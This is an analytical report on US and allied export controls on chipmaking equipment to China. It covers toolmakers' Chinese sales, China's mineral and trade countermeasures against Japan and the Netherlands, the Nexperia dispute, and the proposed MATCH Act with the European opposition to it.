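The House Select Committee on the CCP has better figures for toolmakers. Over 11 months it collected sales data from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for their financial years 2022 to 2024, along with partial data for 2025. It converted euros and yen into dollars at fixed rates, which keeps currency swings out of the comparison. It counted sales to companies on three US lists twice, once including only customers already listed at the time of sale and once including all customers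 listed by February 2025.

ASML, Tokyo Electron and three American companies sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, up 66% from 2022 and equal to 39% of their combined revenue. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of those sales. ASML sold $2.98 billion to customers already on a US list, more than twice as much as Tokyo Electron and nearly four times as much as the three American companies together.

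All five companies cooperated and said they followed the export rules. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reported that the purchases broke no law.

The companies' fiscal years do not match exactly. Tokyo Electron's fiscal 2024 ended in March, so its figures for that year exclude the nine months before BIS listed more fabs in December. A larger problem is that the number of listed customers grew during the study. After BIS added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, a toolmaker's sales to YMTC counted as sales to a restricted company, even if they had not increased.

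The committee found that ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to restricted customers. Much of the increase came from the general growth of their Chinese business. Restricted customers' share of the two companies' Chinese revenue rose by 50%, which still points to a shift towards those customers, but a much smaller one than the tripling suggests.

ASML's $2.98 billion is also a poor measure of backfilling, since no American company could have supplied the lithography machines. Tokyo Electron's sales are more relevant. American sales to restricted customers fell by 56% to $786 million, so they must have been about $1.8 billion in 2022. The $1 billion drop is a rough measure of the business American companies lost, and Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion in sales could account for all of it. But some of those sales were of coater/developers, and Chinese toolmakers and smaller foreign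 ones could have taken some of the orders. American companies might also have sold more to these customers each year if BIS had let them, so their loss could be larger than $1 billion.

### Stockpiling or ordinary demand

ASML and Tokyo Electron give another reason for their Chinese sales, that China was building many fabs for older chips. In its securities report for the year to March 2025, Tokyo Electron attributes part of its growth to Chinese investment in older generations of chips to make the country more self-sufficient. ASML attributed the 2023 surge in its Chinese sales largely to a backlog of orders, which it filled when demand elsewhere weakened.

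The types of machine China bought support this account. Between 2022 and 2024, China's share of ASML's dry lithography machines, an older type that doesn't use water, rose from 36% to 64%. Neither the US nor the Dutch government was about to restrict those machines for the whole country, so Chinese fabs had little reason to rush to buy them. Total sales of chipmaking equipment in China also barely changed, from $49.55 billion in 2024 to $49.31 billion in 2025, according to the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ, 2026). If Chinese companies had simply bought two years' supply in one, spending should have fallen sharply.

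Immersion machines fit the explanation less well. China's share of these machines rose from 26% to 70%, faster than its share of dry machines. The 1980i can make ordinary 28 nm chips, but it can also make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. Chinese fabs bought most of these machines after Washington had restricted the model for advanced fabs. Some fabs probably feared that a restriction would soon cover every Chinese fab, as the Dutch licence requirement did from September 2024.

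Ordinary demand is also hard to separate from a reaction to the controls. China set targets for making its own chips and chipmaking tools in 2015, well before the main restrictions, but the restrictions gave it a stronger reason to pay for them. A state-backed fab may buy a machine both because it expects customers for 28 nm chips and because it fears the machine will be unavailable next year.

Ordinary demand for older chips probably explains most of China's spending, and stockpiling explains much of the timing and some of the immersion purchases. The $38 billion is therefore a poor measure of how badly the controls have failed, since the main controls were never meant to stop the production of older chips. The committee itself found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since 2020, while its share of the market for older chips had risen.

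The two explanations imply different policies. If Chinese fabs were mainly stockpiling, faster coordination between governments would solve much of the problem, because buyers would have less time between an announcement and a ban. If they were mainly building capacity for older chips, faster coordination would change little, and only a much broader ban would reduce the sales. The committee proposes such a ban, on all tools that can process the 300 mm wafers used in most modern fabs. It argues that toolmakers could bear the loss, citing a remark by Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, that chipmakers would build the same fabs elsewhere if China were shut out. But Wennink was talking about demand up to 2030, and he allowed for a "temporary hiccup". Even a temporary disruption could have been severe for Tokyo Electron, which made 44% of its sales in China at the peak.

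## Counter-pressure: what China can threaten and offer

China gives foreign chip companies two kinds of reasons to apply American controls less strictly. Threats are losses that the Chinese government can deliberately impose on a company or its home country, such as by cutting off a mineral or freezing assets. Market incentives are the profits a company would give up by obeying the controls, even if Beijing did nothing.

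### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths. Since 2023 it has built a licensing system for them that resembles the American one for chips.

| Date | Chinese measure | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports to any country | The Dutch order on immersion machines and Japan's 23 controlled items |
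| December 2024 | Ban in principle on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | The US rules on equipment and HBM, a day earlier |
| April 2025 | Licences for yttrium and six other rare earths, for any country | New US tariffs |
| October 2025 | Much wider rare-earth rules, soon suspended | The US rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones |
| January 2026 | Tighter limits on dual-use goods for Japan | The Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan |

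The timing of China's 2023 and 2024 measures suggests that they were a response to chip controls, but they did little harm to the companies that apply those controls. Manufacturers use gallium mostly in power chips, radio chips and LEDs, and germanium in fibre optics and infrared equipment. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix make nearly all their chips on silicon, and TSMC said in July 2023 that it expected no direct effect on its production. The 2024 ban applied only to American buyers.

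China suspended that ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on supplying the US military remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) think the extension roughly follows the timing of the US-China trade truce. China's suspension ends 17 days after the American suspension of the half-ownership rule, so each government could soon bring back a measure if the other does.

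China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 came closest to threatening the five companies directly. China said it would review case by case any rare earths used to make logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment for either. Those categories cover TSMC's main business, Samsung's planned 286-layer lines in Xi'an and much of what ASML and Tokyo Electron sell. China also claimed jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods. A Japanese magnet would have needed a Chinese licence to go to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. On the same day, China blacklisted TechInsights, the research firm that had found a TSMC chip in Huawei's processor. Beijing suspended the rules within about a month, before the part on foreign-made goods had taken effect.

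### Yttrium and the quarrel over Taiwan

The licences of April 2025 stayed in place, and those for the metal yttrium have begun to affect the supply of chipmaking equipment. Etching machines remove material with plasma, an electrically charged gas, which also wears away the inside of the machine. Particles that break off can land on a wafer and ruin chips, so toolmakers coat the exposed parts with yttrium oxide or similar materials. Tokyo Electron, Lam Research and Applied Materials make etching machines, and the fabs that own them need coated replacement parts.

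Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, according to 王 (2026), *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, on the Chinese news site Guancha. Japan's total imports fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. This means Japan roughly tripled its purchases from other countries, but the increase replaced only about a fifth of the lost Chinese supply. The price in Europe reached about $1,150 a kilogram, compared with $9 in China.

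Toolmakers can probably bear the price. If the coatings in one machine took 5 kg of yttrium oxide, the material would cost under $6,000, a tiny part of a machine worth millions. A shortage would hurt them much more. According to *FT* (Наумова, 2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, Japan's stocks would last only a few months. Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, denied this. Most of the known damage has been to companies that make or apply coatings. Mitsui Kinzoku, which processes yttrium for chipmaking equipment, said in August that it had none to spare for exports to China, where it had just opened a sales office. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said its production was unaffected.

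China's dispute with Japan began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could respond if China attacked Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China tightened its controls on dual-use exports to Japan. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* found no shipments of the magnet metals dysprosium and terbium since January, and none of some gallium products from January to April, while germanium exports had hardly changed. China also halted some tungsten exports in February. Memory makers use tungsten for wiring inside NAND chips, so a long stoppage could affect them too.

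China's treatment of Europe is the best evidence that these measures were not mainly about chip controls. The Netherlands restricts ASML much as Japan restricts its toolmakers, yet in October 2026 China and the EU reached an understanding on a "green channel" for rare earths. China's foreign ministry said that month that its controls on Japan were meant to prevent "remilitarization" and attempts to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

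But Beijing has connected minerals to chip controls at other times. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Japan of severe retaliation if it further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals. 王 reports that when American officials asked for more rare earths on a trade call on 6 November 2026, Chinese officials responded by bringing up recent US restrictions. Although the mineral embargo on Japan began over Taiwan, Japan now knows how much such an embargo can hurt.

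### The Japanese lists and the deposits on dichlorosilane

On 29 June 2026 China listed 40 Japanese organisations but banned dual-use exports to only half of them. Chinese companies may not send dual-use goods to the 20 on the export control list, and foreigners may not pass Chinese-made ones on to them, according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026). To export such goods to the other 20, which are on a separate watch list, companies must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military, and China has no deadline for deciding.

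Most of the organisations that China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) names from the first list are defence research institutes and contractors, which is consistent with the military reason China gave. The watch list includes OKI Circuit Technology, which makes circuit boards. China had put another 40 organisations on the two lists on 24 February. Japan had extended its own export controls ten days before that, so a connection is possible, but China did not give this as a reason.

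The September measure concerned a chipmaking material, dichlorosilane, but had a more ordinary legal basis. Fabs use this gas to form thin films in logic and memory chips, and Japan is the leading producer of the very pure kind they need. China's commerce ministry provisionally found that Japanese companies were dumping it, or selling it at unfairly low prices. Since 8 September importers have had to pay a deposit of 80.8% on dichlorosilane from Denal Silane and 99.2% on that from Shin-Etsu Chemical and other Japanese producers. The ministry then increases the deposit by the rate of value-added tax, usually 13%, so a $100,000 shipment from Shin-Etsu requires a deposit of about $112,000.

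The ministry says it opened the case at the request of domestic producers, according to Global Times' *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026). But it did so on 7 January, the day after it tightened the dual-use controls. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) describes the investigation as one of several measures against Japan. Both explanations are probably true, with the Taiwan dispute determining the timing and Chinese producers gaining protection from a strong competitor. The deposits also raise costs for fabs in China that still buy the Japanese gas, including any foreign-owned ones.

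### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, that carmakers buy in enormous numbers. It is a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. The half-ownership rule of 29 September 2025 would have extended the same restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy ministry took the power to block major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared losing technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court then suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and limited Wingtech's control of the company.

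On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but packages most of its chips in China, so carmakers began running short of chips within weeks. China started to allow exports for civilian use in November, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

China was responding to the Dutch intervention at Nexperia, which was about control of the company, not exports to China. But American export controls had helped cause it. Court documents showed that US officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to be exempted from restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

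The dispute continued after the order was suspended because the court's ruling remained in force. Nexperia's Dutch company has stopped sending wafers to the Chinese operations, and Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). In September, Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reported that a Chinese court had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets held by Nexperia and a related company. In November, Nexperia said it was suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they built a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech denies this (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). A week later, the Amsterdam court imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech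 plans to appeal.

Nexperia's chips are much less advanced than TSMC's, but its packaging plant gave China a chokepoint because carmakers could not quickly approve replacements. Samsung and SK Hynix are similarly exposed. China could stop exports from their plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian, but that would also disrupt factories that employ Chinese workers and supply Chinese customers.

### The Chinese market

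The controls cost toolmakers different amounts because Chinese competitors are stronger in some kinds of equipment than in others. Chinese toolmakers have narrowed the gap in etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing but still trail in advanced lithography and some inspection systems, according to Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights told Reuters that Chinese machines can cost 20% to 30% less than comparable foreign ones. If the controls stop Tokyo Electron from selling an etching machine, a Chinese company may get the order, whereas a Chinese fab that can't buy an immersion machine from ASML may have to do without.

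The Chinese company also gains experience. Toolmakers improve their machines by running them in working fabs, where engineers find defects and adjust temperatures, gases and timing over thousands of wafers. A fab that can buy a proven foreign machine has little reason to go through this with an unproven one. Once export controls leave the fab no choice, the Chinese supplier gets the practice it needs to win later orders. Tokyo Electron therefore risks losing those orders as well as the one it had to refuse.

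Deutsche Bank expects four Chinese toolmakers, Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research, to take 25% to 30% of a $28 billion Chinese market in 2026, or $7.0 billion to $8.4 billion. Excluding lithography and measuring equipment, the share of all Chinese suppliers could approach 40%. The bank's market estimate is well below the $49 billion that SEAJ counted for 2025, so the two figures probably cover different things. China's memory makers also create opposing incentives, because they buy from foreign toolmakers and compete with Samsung and SK Hynix.

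Beijing also reserves part of the market for domestic equipment. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, with some flexibility where those suppliers could not yet provide what was needed. Foreign toolmakers therefore have less to gain in the long term from staying on good terms with China, because they may lose many of these sales anyway. They also have a reason to sell as much as they legally can now.

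### How Samsung and SK Hynix hedge

The Korean memory makers are preparing for two risks at their Chinese fabs, that they could lose American equipment and that they could run into trouble for relying on Chinese suppliers. They began testing etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, around 2024, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The fabs rely heavily on etching machines from Lam Research and Applied Materials, and the companies worry that Washington could restrict repairs and replacements for machines they already own, as well as new purchases. The sources said the companies want Chinese machines in reserve to maintain and upgrade existing lines, and have not decided to use them more widely.

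Samsung told Reuters that it had not tested AMEC equipment for its Chinese factory or considered doing so, which contradicts the sources. But Samsung needs Washington to renew its annual licence, so it would have a reason to keep any such tests quiet. SK Hynix declined to comment.

In July 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) described the opposite movement. The two companies were reportedly cutting their dependence on China for materials, components and equipment, and gradually replacing some Chinese machines with ones from South Korea, the US and elsewhere. Both reports could be true if the companies treat their plants in China and South Korea differently. In China, AMEC would be a backup if American suppliers had to leave. In South Korea, AMEC's machines would bring security and intellectual-property risks, and Reuters'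 sources did not make clear whether the companies would ever install them there.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics of the controls, including ASML in its campaign against the MATCH Act, argue that they push China to replace foreign machines sooner. Chinese toolmakers have grown since 2022, but that alone is weak evidence for the argument because China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before then. It had a state programme for chipmaking equipment by 2008 and a national chip investment fund in 2014, and it set self-sufficiency targets in 2015. AMEC is an especially weak example for the critics. It was already making certain etching machines by February 2015, when BIS lifted its controls on them because comparable ones were available from China.

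Separating the effect of the controls from that of earlier state policy requires comparing similar fabs under different restrictions. Morgan Stanley estimated that about 45% of the equipment at YMTC, which lost its American suppliers in 2022, was Chinese, against roughly 15% to 27% at other large Chinese chipmakers. The gap suggests that the controls, as well as earlier state policy, increased the use of Chinese machines. However, some of the other chipmakers faced restrictions too, and YMTC makes NAND, which depends heavily on etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are strongest. Figures for the same fabs before 2022 would show how much of the gap already existed.

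Samsung and SK Hynix provide another test case, since they have no patriotic reason to prefer Chinese equipment. Reuters' sources say the companies began testing AMEC's machines because they feared losing American ones. The lower price might have tempted them even without the controls, but they had run their Chinese fabs mainly on foreign equipment for years. So far there is evidence only of trials, not of large orders.

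The differences between types of equipment count against a strong version of the argument. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, longer than almost any other tool, yet its own suppliers are furthest behind in advanced lithography. Losing access to a foreign machine gives a country a reason to build its own, but doesn't provide the knowledge needed to do it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine but had not made working chips with it.

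The controls have therefore probably sped up substitution where Chinese companies already had usable machines, by helping them win customers sooner. How much time this saved is unknown. Incomplete controls make it harder to estimate, because a Chinese fab that loses access to an American machine may buy a Japanese one instead, which doesn't help the Chinese supplier.

### What Chinese pressure has changed

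None of the five companies is known to have resumed a restricted sale because of a Chinese threat, and none could lawfully do so without a licence. Their governments have not withdrawn their main chip controls under Chinese pressure. The Dutch government backed down over Nexperia, but the next day it issued a revised list of controlled chipmaking equipment that still included the older immersion machines and measuring tools. Japan extended its controls in May 2025, after the warnings that Bloomberg reported, and again in February 2026, after China tightened its own. Taiwan restricted sales to Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. South Korea has adopted few controls that it could reverse.

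The United States made the clearest retreat. After China announced its rare-earth rules in October 2025, the two governments agreed on a truce, and BIS suspended the half-ownership rule that November. China had enough leverage to make Washington set aside a chip-related control, at least temporarily, and the allies had reason to wonder whether they would be left applying restrictions that the United States had traded away.

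Chinese pressure may have had more influence on the controls that allied governments never adopted. Japan has avoided publishing a list of Chinese fabs, the Netherlands has backed away from limits on servicing, and South Korea declined to tell its companies not to replace Micron's sales. Fear of China is a plausible motive in each case, but each government also had a commercial reason to hold back. Open retaliation can also backfire on China. When Japan ran short of yttrium, it turned to the United States for help, which makes it harder for Japan to refuse US requests about its toolmakers.

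## Compelled alignment: the MATCH Act

By the end of 2025 the Netherlands and Japan had restricted many of the machines the US wanted restricted, but neither had publicly barred its companies from supplying and repairing tools at named Chinese fabs. In April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would set allied governments a deadline for matching US controls on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, BIS would have to apply US controls to their companies directly. Compelled alignment means that an ally matches the US rules to avoid this.

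### Which machines and which factories

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. The bill contains two sets of controls, one on particular machines going anywhere in China and one on anything bought by particular factories.

A machine is covered if no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, makes a comparable one in large numbers. US officials would draw up the list of covered machines, but it would have to include every immersion DUV machine, regardless of overlay. The 1.50 nm and 2.40 nm overlay limits that the Dutch and American governments had manoeuvred over since 2023 would no longer matter. The list would also have to include machines for making the vertical connections in HBM stacks and for cryogenic etching, which cuts deep holes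 for flash memory at very low temperatures. Components are covered too, so Germany would probably be an "allied supplier country" because Zeiss makes ASML's optics there.

The factory controls cover any plant in China that makes advanced chips, as well as all plants belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and Chinese toolmakers. An SMIC fab that makes only older car chips could not buy even an ordinary cleaning machine from Japan if the machine had an American part or a chip made with American equipment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying tools for older fabs and later moving them to advanced ones.

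### What allies and BIS would have to do

The bill sets out a sequence that starts on the day it becomes law.

1. The State and Commerce departments immediately begin asking allies to adopt matching controls. Within 60 days they give Congress a list of the covered machines and factories.
2. By day 150, each ally must require licences for the covered machines anywhere in China and for all supplies and repairs to the covered factories. It must also refuse those licences, or have other rules with "the same practical effect".
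3. By the same day, the head of BIS and the secretary of state must either certify that every supplier country has done this or name those that have not.
4. For the countries they name, they must issue regulations that extend US jurisdiction to the machines, ban supplies to the covered factories and refuse licences for repairs.

BIS could establish that jurisdiction through the rules on foreign-made products, or by restricting how toolmakers use American components. ASML is exposed to the second method because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for DUV machines.

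The officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the defense and energy secretaries agreed. The officials would also have to certify that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward matching controls, and that the delay served US security even though China might use it to stockpile. The law would expire after five years.

BIS could already do most of this without Congress. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its equipment rule in 2024 because it preferred to negotiate. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as taking that choice away from the Commerce Department. Officials would still decide whether an ally's rules had the same practical effect, and an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands could interpret that standard generously.

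### How the bill changed

Within three weeks, Baumgartner offered a softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month. Negotiators from both chambers then worked on a version to attach to the annual defence bill. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that this version would let ASML repair restricted machines in China with US permission, instead of banning the repairs.

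| | Bill as introduced | House substitute | Negotiated version, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not public |
| Licences to sell covered machines in China | Refused | Presumption of denial | Not public |
| Repairs | Licence required, then refused | Licence required | Licence required |
| Companies whose plants are covered whatever they make | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers and their partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already under certain US restrictions; Chinese toolmakers | Not public |
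| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | Mostly spared | Spared | Not public |

The change on repairs that appeared in December had been in the House substitute since April. The negotiators seem to have combined it with the original bill's shorter deadline.

How much the change helps ASML depends on how BIS would review the applications. The House substitute includes no explicit presumption of denial for repairs that need a licence. But it also has officials certify each year that they review repair applications "under the same standard", immediately after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. If "the same standard" refers to that presumption, ASML would get few licences. If it only means that the United States and its allies should treat applications alike, BIS could approve many of them. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some observers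 expect BIS to do so, because a collapse in Chinese chip output could raise prices around the world.

The House substitute is stricter than the original on licensing. Both texts let BIS lift its controls on a country that has adopted matching ones, and both require BIS to restore them within 60 days if the country weakens its rules. Under the substitute, the way a country handles licences can also count as weakening its rules. BIS would therefore have to restore its controls on the Netherlands if the Dutch government approved too many sales that BIS would refuse.

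### The Korean and Taiwanese fabs

Both House texts exempt a factory in China if it exists when the bill becomes law and a company from outside the countries of concern still owns and operates it. Samsung's plant in Xi'an, SK Hynix's plants in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC's plant in Nanjing meet these conditions. They would still need their annual US licences for American equipment, and any new plant would be subject to the bill. Neither text defines "facility", so it is less clear whether an extension would be exempt. SK Hynix's empty cleanroom in Dalian probably qualifies because it has already been built.

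The original text withheld this protection from the plants of any company that had a joint development, research or similar agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly run trials of AMEC's machines. Those trials would probably not have counted, but the companies could have lost the exemption by signing a formal development agreement. The House substitute dropped this clause.

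### Where the bill stood on 5 December 2026

The MATCH Act was not yet law. After the House committee approved it by 36 votes to 8, its supporters sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which would be faster than separate votes in both chambers. Congress has passed this annual defence bill every year for more than half a century. To stop one attached measure, a member has to vote against the whole package. The House version of this year's bill authorises about $1.15 trillion, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

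In July the MATCH Act was due to enter the Senate's defence bill along with two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article that the Office of Senator Banks republished. In August three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep all three bills in the final package. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills.

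Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and he gave it on 3 December. He had not signalled support before, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional leaders expected to release the package within days and wanted to finish by 20 December. Both chambers still had to pass it and President Trump to sign it. The White House has told European officials only that the bill is Congress's initiative, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

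### The case for compulsion

The sponsors include Baumgartner in the House and, in the Senate, Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. They base their case on three premises.

**Persuading allies to match American controls has been too slow.** FDD Action (2026), a lobby group that supports the MATCH Act, says the bill would close the gap between American and allied controls. Four years after the American equipment controls of October 2022, no ally has yet publicly banned repairs at advanced Chinese fabs.

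The objection to the Act's premise is that allies have been getting faster at matching American lists of machines, as the Dutch did between 2024 and 2025. The premise is therefore much stronger for repairs and named fabs. The Dutch government backed away from what it had agreed on repairs.

**American companies bear unequal costs.** Congressman Michael Baumgartner wants the United States and its allies to "move in lockstep". *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from his office, quotes a supporter who says the bill would create a level playing field for toolmakers. Figures from the House Select Committee on the CCP partly support the claim of unequal costs, showing that sales to restricted Chinese customers fell for American toolmakers and rose for Tokyo Electron and ASML.

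But no American company makes the lithography machines that ASML sells, so stopping ASML would not win American toolmakers any orders. The complaint about unequal costs is a better argument for controls on Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition machines, which have American competitors. Washington could also make the rules equal by relaxing its own, so the complaint supports having the same rules everywhere but not making them strict. The sponsors reject relaxing the rules because their main aim is to slow China.

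A chokepoint works only if the controls cover every supplier. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* argues that controls should apply uniformly to American and allied companies. Without uniform controls, YMTC kept advancing with Dutch and Japanese suppliers after losing its American ones.

Opponents answer that a complete ban would make China build the missing machines itself. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese competitors to develop their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill partly accounts for this by applying its countrywide controls only to machines that China cannot yet make well in large numbers. Its factory controls have no such limit, so they would stop Tokyo Electron from selling SMIC an etching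 machine even if AMEC could supply one.

A ban on sales would also come late. The consultancy CTS, cited by Faisal, estimates that Chinese plants already have about 343 of ASML's immersion machines. The House committee's percentages imply that about half of them arrived between 2022 and 2024. New sales controls cannot remove these machines, so the completeness argument depends heavily on the bill's limits on repairs, which the negotiators have softened. A licence requirement would let BIS stop repairs at the most advanced fabs and allow them elsewhere, but it would not require BIS to stop any.

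### The European reaction

The Dutch government began lobbying against the MATCH Act in June and became much more outspoken in November, when it realised that the Act's inclusion in the defence bill made it likely to pass. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it" and that his priority was to get the Act out of the defence bill, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). If Congress passes the Act anyway, his government will formally ask Washington not to enforce it.

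The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" the next day and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. He argued that lithography is one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China depend on Europe, and that the United States would not benefit if ASML lost market share. On 2 December he called the bill "extremely unwise". *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron, standing beside him in Paris, said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure.

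Sjoerdsma had taken the matter to the EU's trade ministers on 30 November, and Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed him. Several ministers raised it with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Zeiss warned that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately.

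Chinese state media, which have an interest in making the quarrel look as wide as possible, have covered these statements eagerly. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) notes that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, made one of his objections in Beijing. *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, reports that the EU also said it shared the American aim, and that Šefčovič offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". The Europeans mainly object to who decides, though they also disagree about how much to restrict.

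Šefčovič's defence of the existing controls is less convincing. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that he insisted there was "no leakage". He may be right if he meant illegal diversion of controlled machines, but the Act's sponsors mainly want to stop ASML's legal sales to Chinese customers on American lists.

### Japan's silence

Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would come under the same pressure as ASML, but the Japanese government is not known to have joined the European campaign. Opposing the bill publicly would be awkward while Japan wants American help with its mineral shortages, and supporting it publicly could bring more Chinese retaliation. Compulsion may also harm Japan less than the Netherlands. If BIS imposed the controls, the Japanese government could tell China that it had not chosen them, and it would not have to publish its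 own list of Chinese fabs.

### How much ASML could lose

IO+, citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales if the bill bars it from selling or servicing machines in China. At $1.10 to $1.20 per euro, that is €7.5 billion to €8.2 billion. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, which would be €8 billion if total revenue is €40 billion. The upper estimate would therefore mean losing almost all of ASML's revenue from China.

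That is more than either House version of the bill would require. ASML's Chinese sales include machines and services for the Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants, which the bill mostly spares. ASML could also still sell some older dry lithography machines to Chinese companies outside the covered groups. The $9 billion is best read as an upper limit, or as a guess at what would happen if China retaliated by shutting ASML out.

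JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, 葉 reports. If China would otherwise still provide about 20% of revenue that year, the bank must expect ASML to keep about half of its Chinese sales or to make up some of the loss elsewhere. The second is plausible because companies building AI data centres need chips from fabs outside China, but it depends on whether that demand lasts until 2028.

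ASML earns much less from repairs than from new machines. Services and upgrades in China provided about 4% of its revenue in 2025, and some of that came from foreign-owned plants. Softening the ban on repairs therefore matters less to ASML's finances than to Chinese fabs, which could otherwise lose the use of machines they have already paid for.

### Whether the threat moved anyone in 2026

No ally publicly adopted the main controls the bill calls for. The Netherlands did not ban repairs, Japan did not name Chinese fabs, and South Korea did not adopt matching controls on equipment. Japan extended its export controls in February, before the bill was introduced. The EU's November additions came from its separate effort to get around Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the MATCH Act probably had little influence on them. The Dutch and Japanese governments may have made private concessions,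 as they have before.

The bill moved the Dutch government towards open resistance. In earlier disputes the government had delayed, narrowed or quietly dropped what Washington wanted, but it had not organised other European governments against an American measure on chip tools. Dutch lobbying may have helped keep the softer rule on repairs in the negotiated version, although Baumgartner had proposed that rule before the lobbying began in June.

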